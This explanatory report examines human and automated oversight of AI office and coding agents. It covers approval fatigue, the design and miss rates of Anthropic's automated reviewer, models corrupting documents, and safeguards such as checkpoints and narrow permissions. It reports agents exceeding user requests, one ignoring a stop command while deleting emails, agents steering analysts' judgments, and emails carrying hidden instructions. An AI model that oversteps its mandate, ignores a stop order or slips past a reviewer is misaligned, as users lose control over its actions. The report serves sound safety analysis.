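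The number of prompts matters too. The account manager's task produces two to four approval dialogs, so the early rate of about 17% fits her situation better than the 5%. But Anthropic measured fatigue within single sessions, and she might use Cowork every day for a year. In the app-store experiment on security warnings, a day's break restored only part of people's attention.

Anthropic also benefits from the result. With fewer prompts, Claude Code can work longer without waiting for its user, and Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automated reviewer submit about 25% more code changes. This commercial interest could have influenced the choice of commands, the test environment or the decision to publish. Any such bias would probably favor the automated reviewer over people.

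This could distort the comparison more than the 13.6% figure. If the dangerous commands were of a kind the automated reviewer recognises easily, its 89% would overstate its performance on other commands. In March, Anthropic reported that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Some of those cases were in the sample because an employee had refused the action, so people do catch some in real work. Anthropic added that a user who carefully approves every action would arguably be worse off with the automated reviewer.

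Independent evidence on the automated reviewer is limited. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on tasks that deliberately left the scope or risk of the user's request unclear. According to a summary in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far in such cases.

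Anthropic found a similar gap in real use when it examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions manually, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But users chose their own mode, and if people with riskier projects preferred manual approval, that would explain part of the gap. The comparison also relies on an AI model's grading of the harm.

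### Approving messages, purchases and web actions

None of the experiments on everyday tasks reports how often people refuse a faulty email that an agent is about to send. The closest ones test other actions or combine email with other kinds of work.

In August 2026, Yan recruited people in the United States who did not work in software. The 113 participants in the final analysis each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel, purchases and personal data. The agent took 18 actions, and seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones:

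| Unrequested action | Approved |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32.4% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% |

Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. A traveller could welcome a call to the airport that she hadn't asked for. Excluding that call, the group approved 32% of the unrequested actions. The other six actions are harder to defend, especially permanently deleting a file, but a person who wants travel insurance has not made a mistake by accepting it. The detection rate of about 60% therefore only approximates *d*.

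Yan's experiment also offers evidence on whether users read more carefully when they see fewer prompts. A second group saw only ten prompts, because an AI model had already let eight harmless actions through. The ten included all seven unrequested actions, and this group approved 46.1% of those seven, compared with 40.3% in the first group. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that removing routine prompts helped. An 18-action session may have been too short for fatigue to develop in either group.

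A third group wrote its own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. Yan can't explain why they approved so many more, and they saw only the actions their own rules referred to them. But choosing "ask" clearly protected them less than it seemed to. All three groups reported a strong sense of control.

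Hossain and colleagues studied approval requests for email and calendars, cloud documents and purchasing. People refused between 45% and 75.8% of harmful requests, depending on which of the four dialogs they saw. The results don't separate email from the other work.

The study separates faults that are visible in the request itself, such as a forbidden recipient, from faults that depend on the agent's earlier steps. People still approved 7 of 40 harmful requests with faults of the first kind when they saw the best dialog, and 10 of 40 when they saw a full log of the agent's steps. The forbidden recipient is the closest match to the wrong Anna, but the participants could check it against the user's original restriction, which was on the screen. The account manager could rely only on her own knowledge of which Anna she meant.

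People who can change an action as well as refuse it may introduce mistakes. In one comparison in *Plan-Then-Execute*, the agent carried out its plan either automatically or with a person checking every step. Of the 124 people who checked steps, 114 changed at least one action. On average, 54% of results were correct without checking and 53% with it. Checking raised the success rate for planning a trip from 6% to 23%, because people corrected the agent's poor choice of itinerary. For setting an alarm, which the agent usually got right, the rate was 95% without checking and 89% with it. The formula for harm leaves out correct actions that a user spoils, so it can make approval look slightly better than it is.

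*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested supervision on websites designed to manipulate visitors. Participants watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, and letting the video continue counted as approval, so the experiment resembles watching an agent more than answering an approval dialog. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, supervising the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and increased their mental effort.

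Anthropic's testers, who each saw only one bad action, had by far the lowest detection rate:

| Experiment | What people reviewed | Share of actions that were bad | Bad actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding commands | One per session | 13.6% |
| scalex.dev | Coding commands in a game | About 34% | About 66% |
| Yan, every action needing approval | Everyday tasks | 39% | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Email, documents and purchasing | 50% | 45% |

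These experiments differ in too many ways to show that frequency caused the gap. But an office worker whose agent is wrong 2% of the time is much more like Anthropic's testers. She has little reason to expect a fault in any particular email, and most of the emails she has read didn't need checking.

A company deciding how much to rely on approval should therefore plan for a detection rate closer to 13.6% than to 50%, unless it has its own measurements. It could get them much as Anthropic did, by having employees do ordinary tasks in test accounts, addressing one of the emails to the wrong customer, and counting how many people select Send.

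## Checking progress and finished documents

The account manager can review Cowork's work in three ways: by answering approval prompts, by watching the steps as Cowork carries them out, and by reading the finished report.

| Kind of review | What she sees | What she can do about a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Watching steps | Short descriptions of what Cowork is doing | Pause, redirect or cancel the task |
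| Approving an action | A preview of the email and its recipients | Stop the email |
| Checking a document | The text and figures themselves | Correct the file before anyone receives it |

For documents, reading the finished file matters most, because Cowork may create the report without an approval prompt and the email preview may not show attachments. The account manager could therefore check the email's recipients and text and still send a report she has never opened.

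In its application card, Microsoft tells users to treat generated documents as drafts and to review them before they approve sending or sharing them. Microsoft also rules out uses that need guaranteed accuracy without human review, such as legal filings.

### Following the work in Cowork

Cowork shows its progress in a panel beside the conversation. According to Microsoft's user manual, a bar shows the percentage of tasks complete and a log lists the steps. The panel also has an input folder for files the user supplied and an output folder for files Cowork created.

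A soft pause stops Cowork after it finishes its current step, while a hard pause stops it immediately, even in the middle of a step. Microsoft recommends the soft pause for checking intermediate results. The account manager could use one after Cowork builds the spreadsheet, before any mistake in the totals spreads to the report and the email, but she has to be watching at the right moment.

She can also send a message while Cowork is busy. The message joins a queue, and Cowork changes its approach if needed. A correction such as "include the escalated cases" may therefore reach Cowork after it has written the relevant paragraph. A hard pause stops the work sooner.

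Microsoft says that leaving out the individual steps of background operations, such as scripts, "keeps the conversation focused on results". Leaving them out also hides some of the work a reviewer might most want to see, since an agent may well use a script to filter records and add up totals.

### What a log reveals about a figure

In the account manager's report, Cowork gives nine unresolved cases instead of 14 because it leaves out five marked "escalated". The log might correctly show that Cowork searched the case records, created a spreadsheet and wrote a report, and the progress bar would reach 100%. Cowork made the mistake while writing, when it decided which cases count as unresolved, and a short description of that step doesn't include that decision.

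A log makes a wrong source or a missing step easier to spot. If it showed that Cowork had opened the previous quarter's records, the account manager would know the figures were wrong without checking any of them. Microsoft's application card similarly says that showing each step helps users notice when Cowork is "heading in an unintended direction".

A fuller record can also reveal the decisions an agent made. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) examines agents that carry out whole statistical analyses, using their code and complete traces of their work. The researchers could identify choices such as how an agent had measured employment, and could run the code to see how each choice related to the statistical significance of the result. In one case, Claude wrote that it had not led with its most striking result because picking the best of "about 30 looks" would overstate the evidence.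 Someone who read only a headline result might never learn how many others the agent had looked at.

The equivalent for the support report might be a line of code that counts only cases with the status "open", which few account managers would want to read. A note under the figure saying that it excludes escalated cases would show the same decision to every reader, including the customer.

### Errors in delegated documents

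Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much language models damage documents they edit. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, they tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

Marking thousands of edits by hand would be slow, so the researchers used pairs of instructions in which the second reverses the first. In one pair, the model splits an organisation's accounts into a separate file for each category of expense, then merges the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original accounts, so any difference is damage. They chained ten of these round trips, making 20 edits in all, and ran each edit in a new session.

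A program scored each result from 0 to 100 by its similarity to the original. By the end, the three best models had lost an average of 25 points, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50. The table shows those three and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Microsoft's application card lists as one of Cowork's models. A severe failure is a single round trip that lowered the score by at least ten points.

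| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a severe failure within 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 66.0 | 53.2% |

Severe failures accounted for about 80% of the total damage. The models often completed one round trip almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in the next. A user who finds nothing wrong in the first few edits therefore has weak grounds for trusting the rest.

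Weaker models mostly damaged documents by deleting content, while the strongest mostly altered it. An altered figure is probably harder to notice than a missing section, because the page still looks complete.

These scores make the account manager's task look riskier than it is. She asked for one short report, so the results after two edits are more relevant than those after 20. After two edits, GPT 5.4 also scored higher on shorter documents, with 97.3 at about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 90.1 at about 10,000. One serious change can lower a score by many points, so a score of 75 doesn't mean that a quarter of the sentences are wrong.

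The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones probably do better. Scores after 20 edits rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, which is 16 months newer. Most of the tests also ran without tools. When the researchers gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, scores fell by another six points on average. But the researchers describe their setup as basic, so Cowork's software may handle documents better.

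The experiment doesn't test writing a new report from source records, where a model can misread or omit something without damaging any existing text. But Laban and colleagues conclude that users still need to monitor these systems closely.

### How people check what AI produces

In Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 examples, and reported thinking critically in 59% of them. They also explained in their own words what they had done, or why they had done nothing:

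| What people described | Number of people, out of 319 |
|---|---|
| Checking output against objective criteria, such as whether code runs | 125 |
| Comparing it with outside sources or their own knowledge | 114 |
| Checking the sources that the AI cited | 23 |
| Relying on the AI because they trusted it | 83 |
| Finding the output hard to inspect, often for lack of knowledge | 58 |
| Lacking time | 44 |

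The table counts only people who mentioned each point, so more than 23 may have checked cited sources. The 59% could be too high, because the survey began with examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of a generated email, and people may like to describe themselves as careful.

People who were more confident in the AI tended to check its work less. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about a halving of the odds that a person reported any critical thinking, while each extra point of confidence in their own ability to evaluate the output was associated with odds about a third higher. The survey can't establish causation, but the pattern fits the account manager's position. She knows this customer well and is better placed than most to question the nine, unless a run of good reports has persuaded her that Cowork gets such figures right.

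Time pressure may override both. One sales representative with a daily quota told Lee and colleagues that AI saved time but left little room to think about the result.

Knowing the subject helps people deal with mistakes as well as find them. In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that experts in a task's field succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors, while coding skill mattered less.

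But expertise offers less protection when the fault is a questionable choice that the agent supports with a good argument. Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin tested this in an experiment published in October 2026. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code to assess an advice programme for farms run by a fictional cooperative.

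Each analyst had to make four decisions about method, each between two reasonable options. One decision was whether to measure productivity as harvest per hectare or per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. For each decision, the researchers secretly tossed a coin and told the agent which option to favour. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to give it up if the evidence went against it.

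The analysts agreed with the agents in 86% of decisions, compared with about half if the agents had had no influence. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives a range of 81% to 92% across the four decisions. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when the agent agreed with them.

Many analysts didn't seem to notice the agent's influence. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% reused at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% said where it came from. About half considered the final recommendation more their own judgment than the agent's.

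The agents had less effect on that recommendation. Mediafax reports that 54% of analysts recommended expanding the programme to all the farms when the agent favoured doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured a different approach. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the effect on the recommendation as a whole fell just short of statistical significance in the main analysis.

The 86% suggests that a reviewer who works through an analysis with the agent won't necessarily provide an independent check on it. It isn't a rate of missed errors, because following a sound argument for a reasonable option isn't a mistake, as TecnoAndroid points out. The researchers had also deliberately made the agents more opinionated than usual.

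Suppose Cowork explained its count of nine by saying that another team now handles the escalated cases, so the support desk no longer counts them as unresolved. The account manager might find this convincing, but the freight firm probably would not, because it is still waiting for an answer on all 14. One remedy the researchers propose is to ask for the expert's opinion before the agent gives its own. The account manager could do this herself by writing down what "unresolved" includes before she delegates the report.

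### Whether review cancels the gain

One objection to delegating documents is that checking them properly takes as long as writing them. The following times are invented. They leave out the time Cowork spends working, because the account manager can do something else meanwhile.

| Minutes of her time | Written by hand | Delegated, with a normal review | Delegated, with every source checked |
|---|---|---|---|
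| Writing | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructing Cowork | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Reviewing | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Expected repairs | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 120 | 68 | 128 |

The 18 minutes for repairs could come from a 30% chance of a problem that takes an hour to fix. With a normal review, delegating saves her 52 minutes. If she checks every source, delegating takes her eight minutes longer than writing the report herself. The two options take the same time if she spends 92 minutes on review.

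A full check takes so long because she has to redo much of the original reading. When she writes the report by hand, she opens each case anyway and learns that five of them are escalated, but when Cowork writes it, she has to go back to the cases only to check whether Cowork read them correctly.

The table leaves out the harm from mistakes she misses, which a full check is meant to prevent. Suppose the extra hour of checking lowers the chance of a serious mistake reaching the customer by ten percentage points. The hour is worth spending only if she would lose more than ten hours to such a mistake. Some reports are that important, but she would do slightly better to write those by hand, unless a delegated and fully checked report is more accurate than her own.

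A survey gives the objection some support. *AI is cutting hours of office work*, by Christopher in the Los Angeles Times, reports that 6,000 workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia said AI saved them about 11 hours a week, and that they spent more than six hours a week checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. If the 11 hours don't already allow for that work, the real saving is less than five. Glean, which sells workplace AI, sponsors the institute behind the survey, and people are often poor judges of how they spend their time.

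In the same survey, 41% of workers said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work that they couldn't explain if asked, so part of the time saved may come from skipped checks. Lee and colleagues' results could be read the same way. People said that evaluating and checking quality took less effort with AI than without it in 55% of the examples they rated, and more effort in only 16%.

The problem grows as people delegate more work. Anthropic studied its own staff in 2026 and found that reading everything the agents produced in non-technical departments would take more than half a working week, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the share of the staff's interactive sessions devoted to directing, setting up and supervising agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025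 to 22% in spring 2026. Anthropic uses agents far more than most companies, but an office worker who delegates ten reports a week also has to find time to read them.

### Making review cheaper

The objection assumes that checking a source takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose the 100 minutes go to checking the report's 20 figures at five minutes each, mostly spent finding the right record. If every figure linked to the rows it came from, and a check then took two minutes, she could check all 20 in 40 minutes. The total would fall from 128 minutes to 68, the same as with a normal review.

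Links are good at showing that a figure has a source but less good at showing what the agent left out. A link from the figure of nine would lead to nine genuine unresolved cases, and the account manager would have to notice that five others were missing. Links also help only the people who follow them.

She could also check a sample. If she picks five of the 20 figures at random, she has an 81% chance of finding at least one mistake when five figures are wrong, but only a 25% chance when one is. Random sampling is therefore a good way to catch a report with errors throughout, but it will often miss the occasional severe error that Laban and colleagues found. She can improve her chances of catching a severe error by choosing the figures that matter most to the customer, such as the number of unresolved cases, which takes a minute to compare with the spreadsheet.

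For an existing document, tracked changes can save more time than either. If the account manager asks Cowork to update one paragraph of a contract summary, she can review the marked changes and skip the rest, as long as the software compares the two versions itself and doesn't rely on the agent to list its changes. An accidental change to a price on another page would then be marked too. Tracked changes help little with a new report or a document that the agent has reorganised, because nearly every line may be marked. Reorganised documents also need the most checking, since Laban and colleagues found that tasks such as splitting, merging and classifying content caused more damage than local edits.

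Automatic checks take almost none of the user's time. To score their experiment, Laban and colleagues wrote a program for each field that breaks documents into parts and compares the parts. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, quantities and steps. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score sharply, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms has no effect. General-purpose comparisons, including judgments by GPT 5.4, were much less reliable and accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in the specialised programs' scores.

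A similar program could compare the figures in the account manager's report with those in the spreadsheet. It would flag the report's count of nine unresolved cases because the spreadsheet has 14. If Cowork had left the escalated cases out of both files, the comparison would find nothing, but checking the totals against the original records could still catch the mistake. If the records show that the freight firm had 60 cases in the quarter, and the report counts 46 as resolved and nine as unresolved, five are missing.

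## Ways to rely less on the user's attention

A program can compare the report's totals with the case records without the account manager's attention. An agent can also rely on her less by asking her less often or at better moments, working in a way that makes mistakes easy to fix, or submitting its actions to a second AI model instead of to her.

### Asking less often

An approval gate that stops more actions gives the user more chances to catch a mistake, but it may also tire her. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this trade-off for a coding agent.

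In the model, software gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. It lets actions below a threshold run and sends the rest to a human reviewer. A dangerous action can get through in two ways: the software lets it run, or a tired reviewer approves it. The reviewer's reliability depends only on how many requests she has answered:

**r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))**

Here *r* is the chance that the user refuses a dangerous action, *n* is the number of requests so far, and *C* is her capacity. She refuses every dangerous action until the number of requests exceeds her capacity. After that, the chance falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, it reaches that minimum at the 65th request.

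Turan ran the model on 125 coding actions, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about everything was worse in all three cases. But this is a simulation, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

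The 64% to 72% would be a poor target for an office agent, because Turan classed 83 of the 125 actions (66%) as dangerous, whereas only 2% of actions were wrong in the earlier worked example. Turan's classification is also debatable. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, one called 87 of the actions safe and another only 45.

The model is more useful for showing when asking less often helps. Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 answers 100 requests a day, with the wrong actions spread evenly among them. By Turan's formula, she catches about 56% of the wrong actions. If she answers only 40 requests, she catches 94% of the wrong actions among them, but this is an improvement only if those 40 requests include at least 59% of the day's wrong actions. If the software picks the 40 at random, she catches about 38% of the day's wrong actions, which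 is worse than reviewing everything.

Letting users choose what to review didn't work well in Yan's experiment on everyday tasks. Participants who wrote their own rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, while those who reviewed every action saw 18. But the rule-writers let through about 60% of the actions nobody had requested, compared with 40% in the other group. Their "allow" rules caused only 15 of these 148 failures. They approved the other 133 themselves when prompted. The rule-writers also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time they spent writing rules.

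### Asking at a better moment

A user can approve a plan before the work starts instead of approving each step. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and writes a plan, and the software normally blocks edits to the project's files until the user accepts it. The user can edit the plan, send the agent back to keep planning, or accept the plan and choose whether to review each later edit.

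A plan for the account manager's task could list the three recipients and their companies, so she might spot the wrong Anna before Cowork wrote anything. The plan couldn't show the wrong number of unresolved cases, because Cowork wouldn't have counted them yet.

Claude Code's users read plans, judging by how often they reject them, but an agent may not follow the plan they approve. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A plan protects users better if the software makes the agent follow it. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the older version of Claude's browser panel lists the websites Claude intends to use, and the user has to approve any others separately. An office agent could similarly stop if an email's recipients differed from those in the plan.

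The user can also check the work partway through. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents. They typically noticed a bad result, looked back through the steps for the cause, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. Checking late leaves more work to redo, while checking after every step wastes time when nothing is wrong. Zhou and colleagues then built a model that chooses checkpoints to minimize the expected total time.

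They then compared these checkpoints with a single check at the end, using 48 participants. Tasks took 13.54% less time with the checkpoints, and 39 participants preferred them. Finishing faster doesn't mean people caught more errors, though. For the account manager, a good checkpoint would be after Cowork builds the spreadsheet and before it writes the report.

Showing the user every step is a poor substitute for choosing the right step to show. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a long display of an agent's steps and summaries. More informative prompts also take effort. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the dialog that more than halved harmful approvals also raised participants' average score on a workload questionnaire from 27 to 43.

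### Keeping the reviewer alert

Mitchell and colleagues expect people who supervise agents to lose skill, and they propose remedies for software designers and employers. Their position paper includes no new experiments, and most of the remedies come from earlier research on automation.

Deliberate friction makes the user think before she approves. The software might ask what assumption her approval rests on, or have her record her own answer before it shows the agent's. If the account manager had written down that about a dozen cases were unresolved, Cowork's count of nine would look odd to her. Recording an answer first is meant to stop people from anchoring on the AI's suggestion, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research that supports it. They also cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. A busy user could also type anything to get past the question.

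Employers could also plant known errors in the agent's work and see who catches them. For example, the software could show an email addressed to the wrong customer but never send it. An employee who approved it might get a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers used a planted command in much the same way, so there is good evidence that planted errors can measure attention. The experiment didn't test whether they also improve attention, but they might, because people refused more bad actions in experiments where bad actions were common. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the results in performance evaluations.

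Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. The nearest test is the app-store experiment on security warnings, where a break of a day or more partly restored people's attention. That supports breaks more than rotation. Rotating approvals between people would also be awkward here, because a colleague who took over from the account manager wouldn't know which Anna she meant.

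Practice without AI is meant to preserve the knowledge that a reviewer needs. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link long use of AI to weaker skills, but these studies don't show that such practice helps. The time it takes is easier to estimate than the benefit. If the account manager wrote every fifth report without AI, she would give up a fifth of the time that delegation saves her, but she would get regular practice at counting the unresolved cases herself.

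### Making mistakes cheaper

If the mail program holds each message for, say, an hour after the user approves it, she can still cancel it during that time. If the account manager opens the report after selecting Send and sees the wrong figure, she can cancel the email, correct the file and send it again.

Delaying an action takes none of the user's attention when nothing is wrong, but it prevents harm only if someone notices the mistake in time. In the earlier example, 12.8 of 1,000 actions were wrong and took effect. If the user noticed and withdrew a quarter of those during the delay, the number would fall to 9.6. A delay would not help with an email sent at night if nobody looked at it before delivery. It would also be a nuisance when a customer was waiting for a document.

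Sending a link instead of an attachment also makes mistakes easier to fix. With a link to the report in her OneDrive, the account manager could change the nine to a 14 for every reader or remove the wrong Anna's access. Neither would help if Anna had already read the report.

Version history keeps earlier copies of a file, so a user can reverse a bad edit. Programmers have long used a similar system called version control, and Anthropic relies on it in Claude Code. When an automated reviewer is in use, the agent can edit most files in the project folder without a check, because the programmer can review those changes later. An office worker could treat edits to her own documents the same way. But she will restore an earlier version only if she notices the error, and she may not notice an altered price on page six for months.

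Narrow permissions limit the damage from mistakes that nobody notices. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* recommends giving the agent its own working folder, keeping backups, and not scheduling tasks that send messages. It also distinguishes tools that read from tools that act. An attacker who hides instructions in an email succeeds only if the agent reads the email and can take a harmful action. An agent that only summarises the account manager's inbox could therefore work without a sending tool.

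Some actions are better banned outright. In Chrome, Anthropic prohibits Claude from making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting emails or files, whatever permissions the user has given. Claude Cowork can permanently delete files after the user agrees.

A ban is strongest when the software withholds the tool an agent would need to break it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Some of Anthropic's prohibitions, such as the one on financial advice, are hard to enforce by withholding a tool and probably depend on the model's behaviour.

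Bans work well for actions the agent never needs to take. The account manager loses nothing if Cowork can't make payments, but a ban on emailing customers would remove much of her reason for using it.

### Letting an automated reviewer decide

Anthropic released auto mode, its automated reviewer for Claude Code, as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and made it generally available on 10 July (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August, Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

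In late October, Anthropic began extending that default to most Claude apps on the same plans. The change affects office work because Claude Cowork can send email. On Enterprise plans, most new Cowork tasks still start in manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*.

**How it judges an action.** In Claude Code, a proposed action normally goes through these steps:

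1. The software applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. It ignores very broad allow rules, such as one that covers every Python script.
2. It allows actions that only read information and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the automated reviewer.
4. If the reviewer allows the action, it runs. If the reviewer blocks it, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer way or asks the user.

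In the design Anthropic described in March, the reviewer starts with a quick yes-or-no decision and blocks when in doubt. If it decides to block, it considers the same information again, reasoning step by step. In Anthropic's tests, the quick decision alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. Adding the second step cut that to 0.4%.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and a file of standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes tool results, such as the text of a web page, because they could contain hidden instructions. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer did worse on cases where an agent had gone too far. When the reviewer received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things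 that users had clearly requested.

Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. The reviewer should block this because the job might belong to someone else. It should also enforce any limit the user states, such as not publishing anything until she has looked at it. But the software can drop that limit when it shortens the history of a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

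After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to answer, the blocked action doesn't run.

The second look prevents many false alarms, but it also lets more harmful actions through. In Anthropic's March test on 52 real cases, the quick decision alone missed 6.6%, and the full process missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The test also couldn't include harmful actions that nobody had noticed.

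In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user asked an agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's recorded history. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions but found no fix worth its side effects.

In the flagged Claude Code sessions that Anthropic compared, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). All the sessions came from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. An AI model scored the harm from 0 to 10, and "serious" meant at least a 7, such as deleting rows from a company's live database. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

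The sessions may not be comparable, partly because users chose their own mode. Many Claude Code users also had allow rules, so some harmful actions in manual sessions may have run without a prompt. Those cases would be failures of standing permissions rather than of a person's review.

The percentages also leave out how often Anthropic flagged sessions in each mode. The figures below use invented flagging rates to show why that matters:

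| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

Here auto mode has the lower percentage but more harmful sessions. Anthropic may instead have flagged manual sessions more often, in which case auto mode's real advantage would be larger than the percentages suggest. The comparison is consistent with the experiment in which the automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did, but it is weak evidence of how much harm auto mode prevents.

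### What an automated reviewer can't know about an email

Suppose Claude Cowork had done the account manager's task, and that its automated reviewer receives the same kinds of information as the one in Claude Code. The reviewer might stop the email to the wrong Anna, since choosing a recipient by a partial match is much like choosing a job by its name. But it wouldn't receive the results of the contact search, only the request for "Anna in operations" and an address. An address at another company would look suspicious, but a personal one might not.

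The wrong figure would probably get through. The reviewer wouldn't receive the case records, and Anthropic's published rules for the reviewer concern dangerous actions, not the accuracy of a report.

A harder problem is that the recipient reads an email as the sender's own words. Suppose the account manager asks the agent to apologise for the five escalated cases, and the agent writes that her company failed the customer. An automated reviewer can check that she asked for an apology and that the email contains nothing confidential. It can't tell whether she means to admit fault, because she may not decide that until she reads the sentence. It also has no record of that morning's phone call, in which the customer asked her to keep the matter out of writing.

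When a user approves an email, she is therefore partly adopting it as her own, which another model can't do for her. Anthropic's browser guide reflects this to some extent by suggesting that users stay close to the work, or switch to manual approval, for "messages sent as you".

Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says that, by default, Claude in auto mode can send, reply to and forward Gmail messages without asking, unless an automated check flags them or the user's organisation requires approval. It warns that the check "can miss risky actions".

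Users can change what happens for each tool. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes four settings, which would work as follows for a tool that sends email:

| Setting for the email tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode, with no automated check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Sends | Normally sends without a check | Sends |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Sends unless the check flags it | Sends |
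| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Doesn't send | Doesn't send | Doesn't send |

Team and Enterprise administrators control whether "Always allow" works for tools that change data, and Anthropic leaves it off by default. Copilot Cowork apparently has no such control.

"Always ask", which Anthropic is still rolling out, suits the account manager best. She would see a prompt for each email, while the automated reviewer checked the rest of the task. But her answer replaces the automated check for that tool, so if she selects "Allow once" without reading the email, neither she nor the automated reviewer has checked it.
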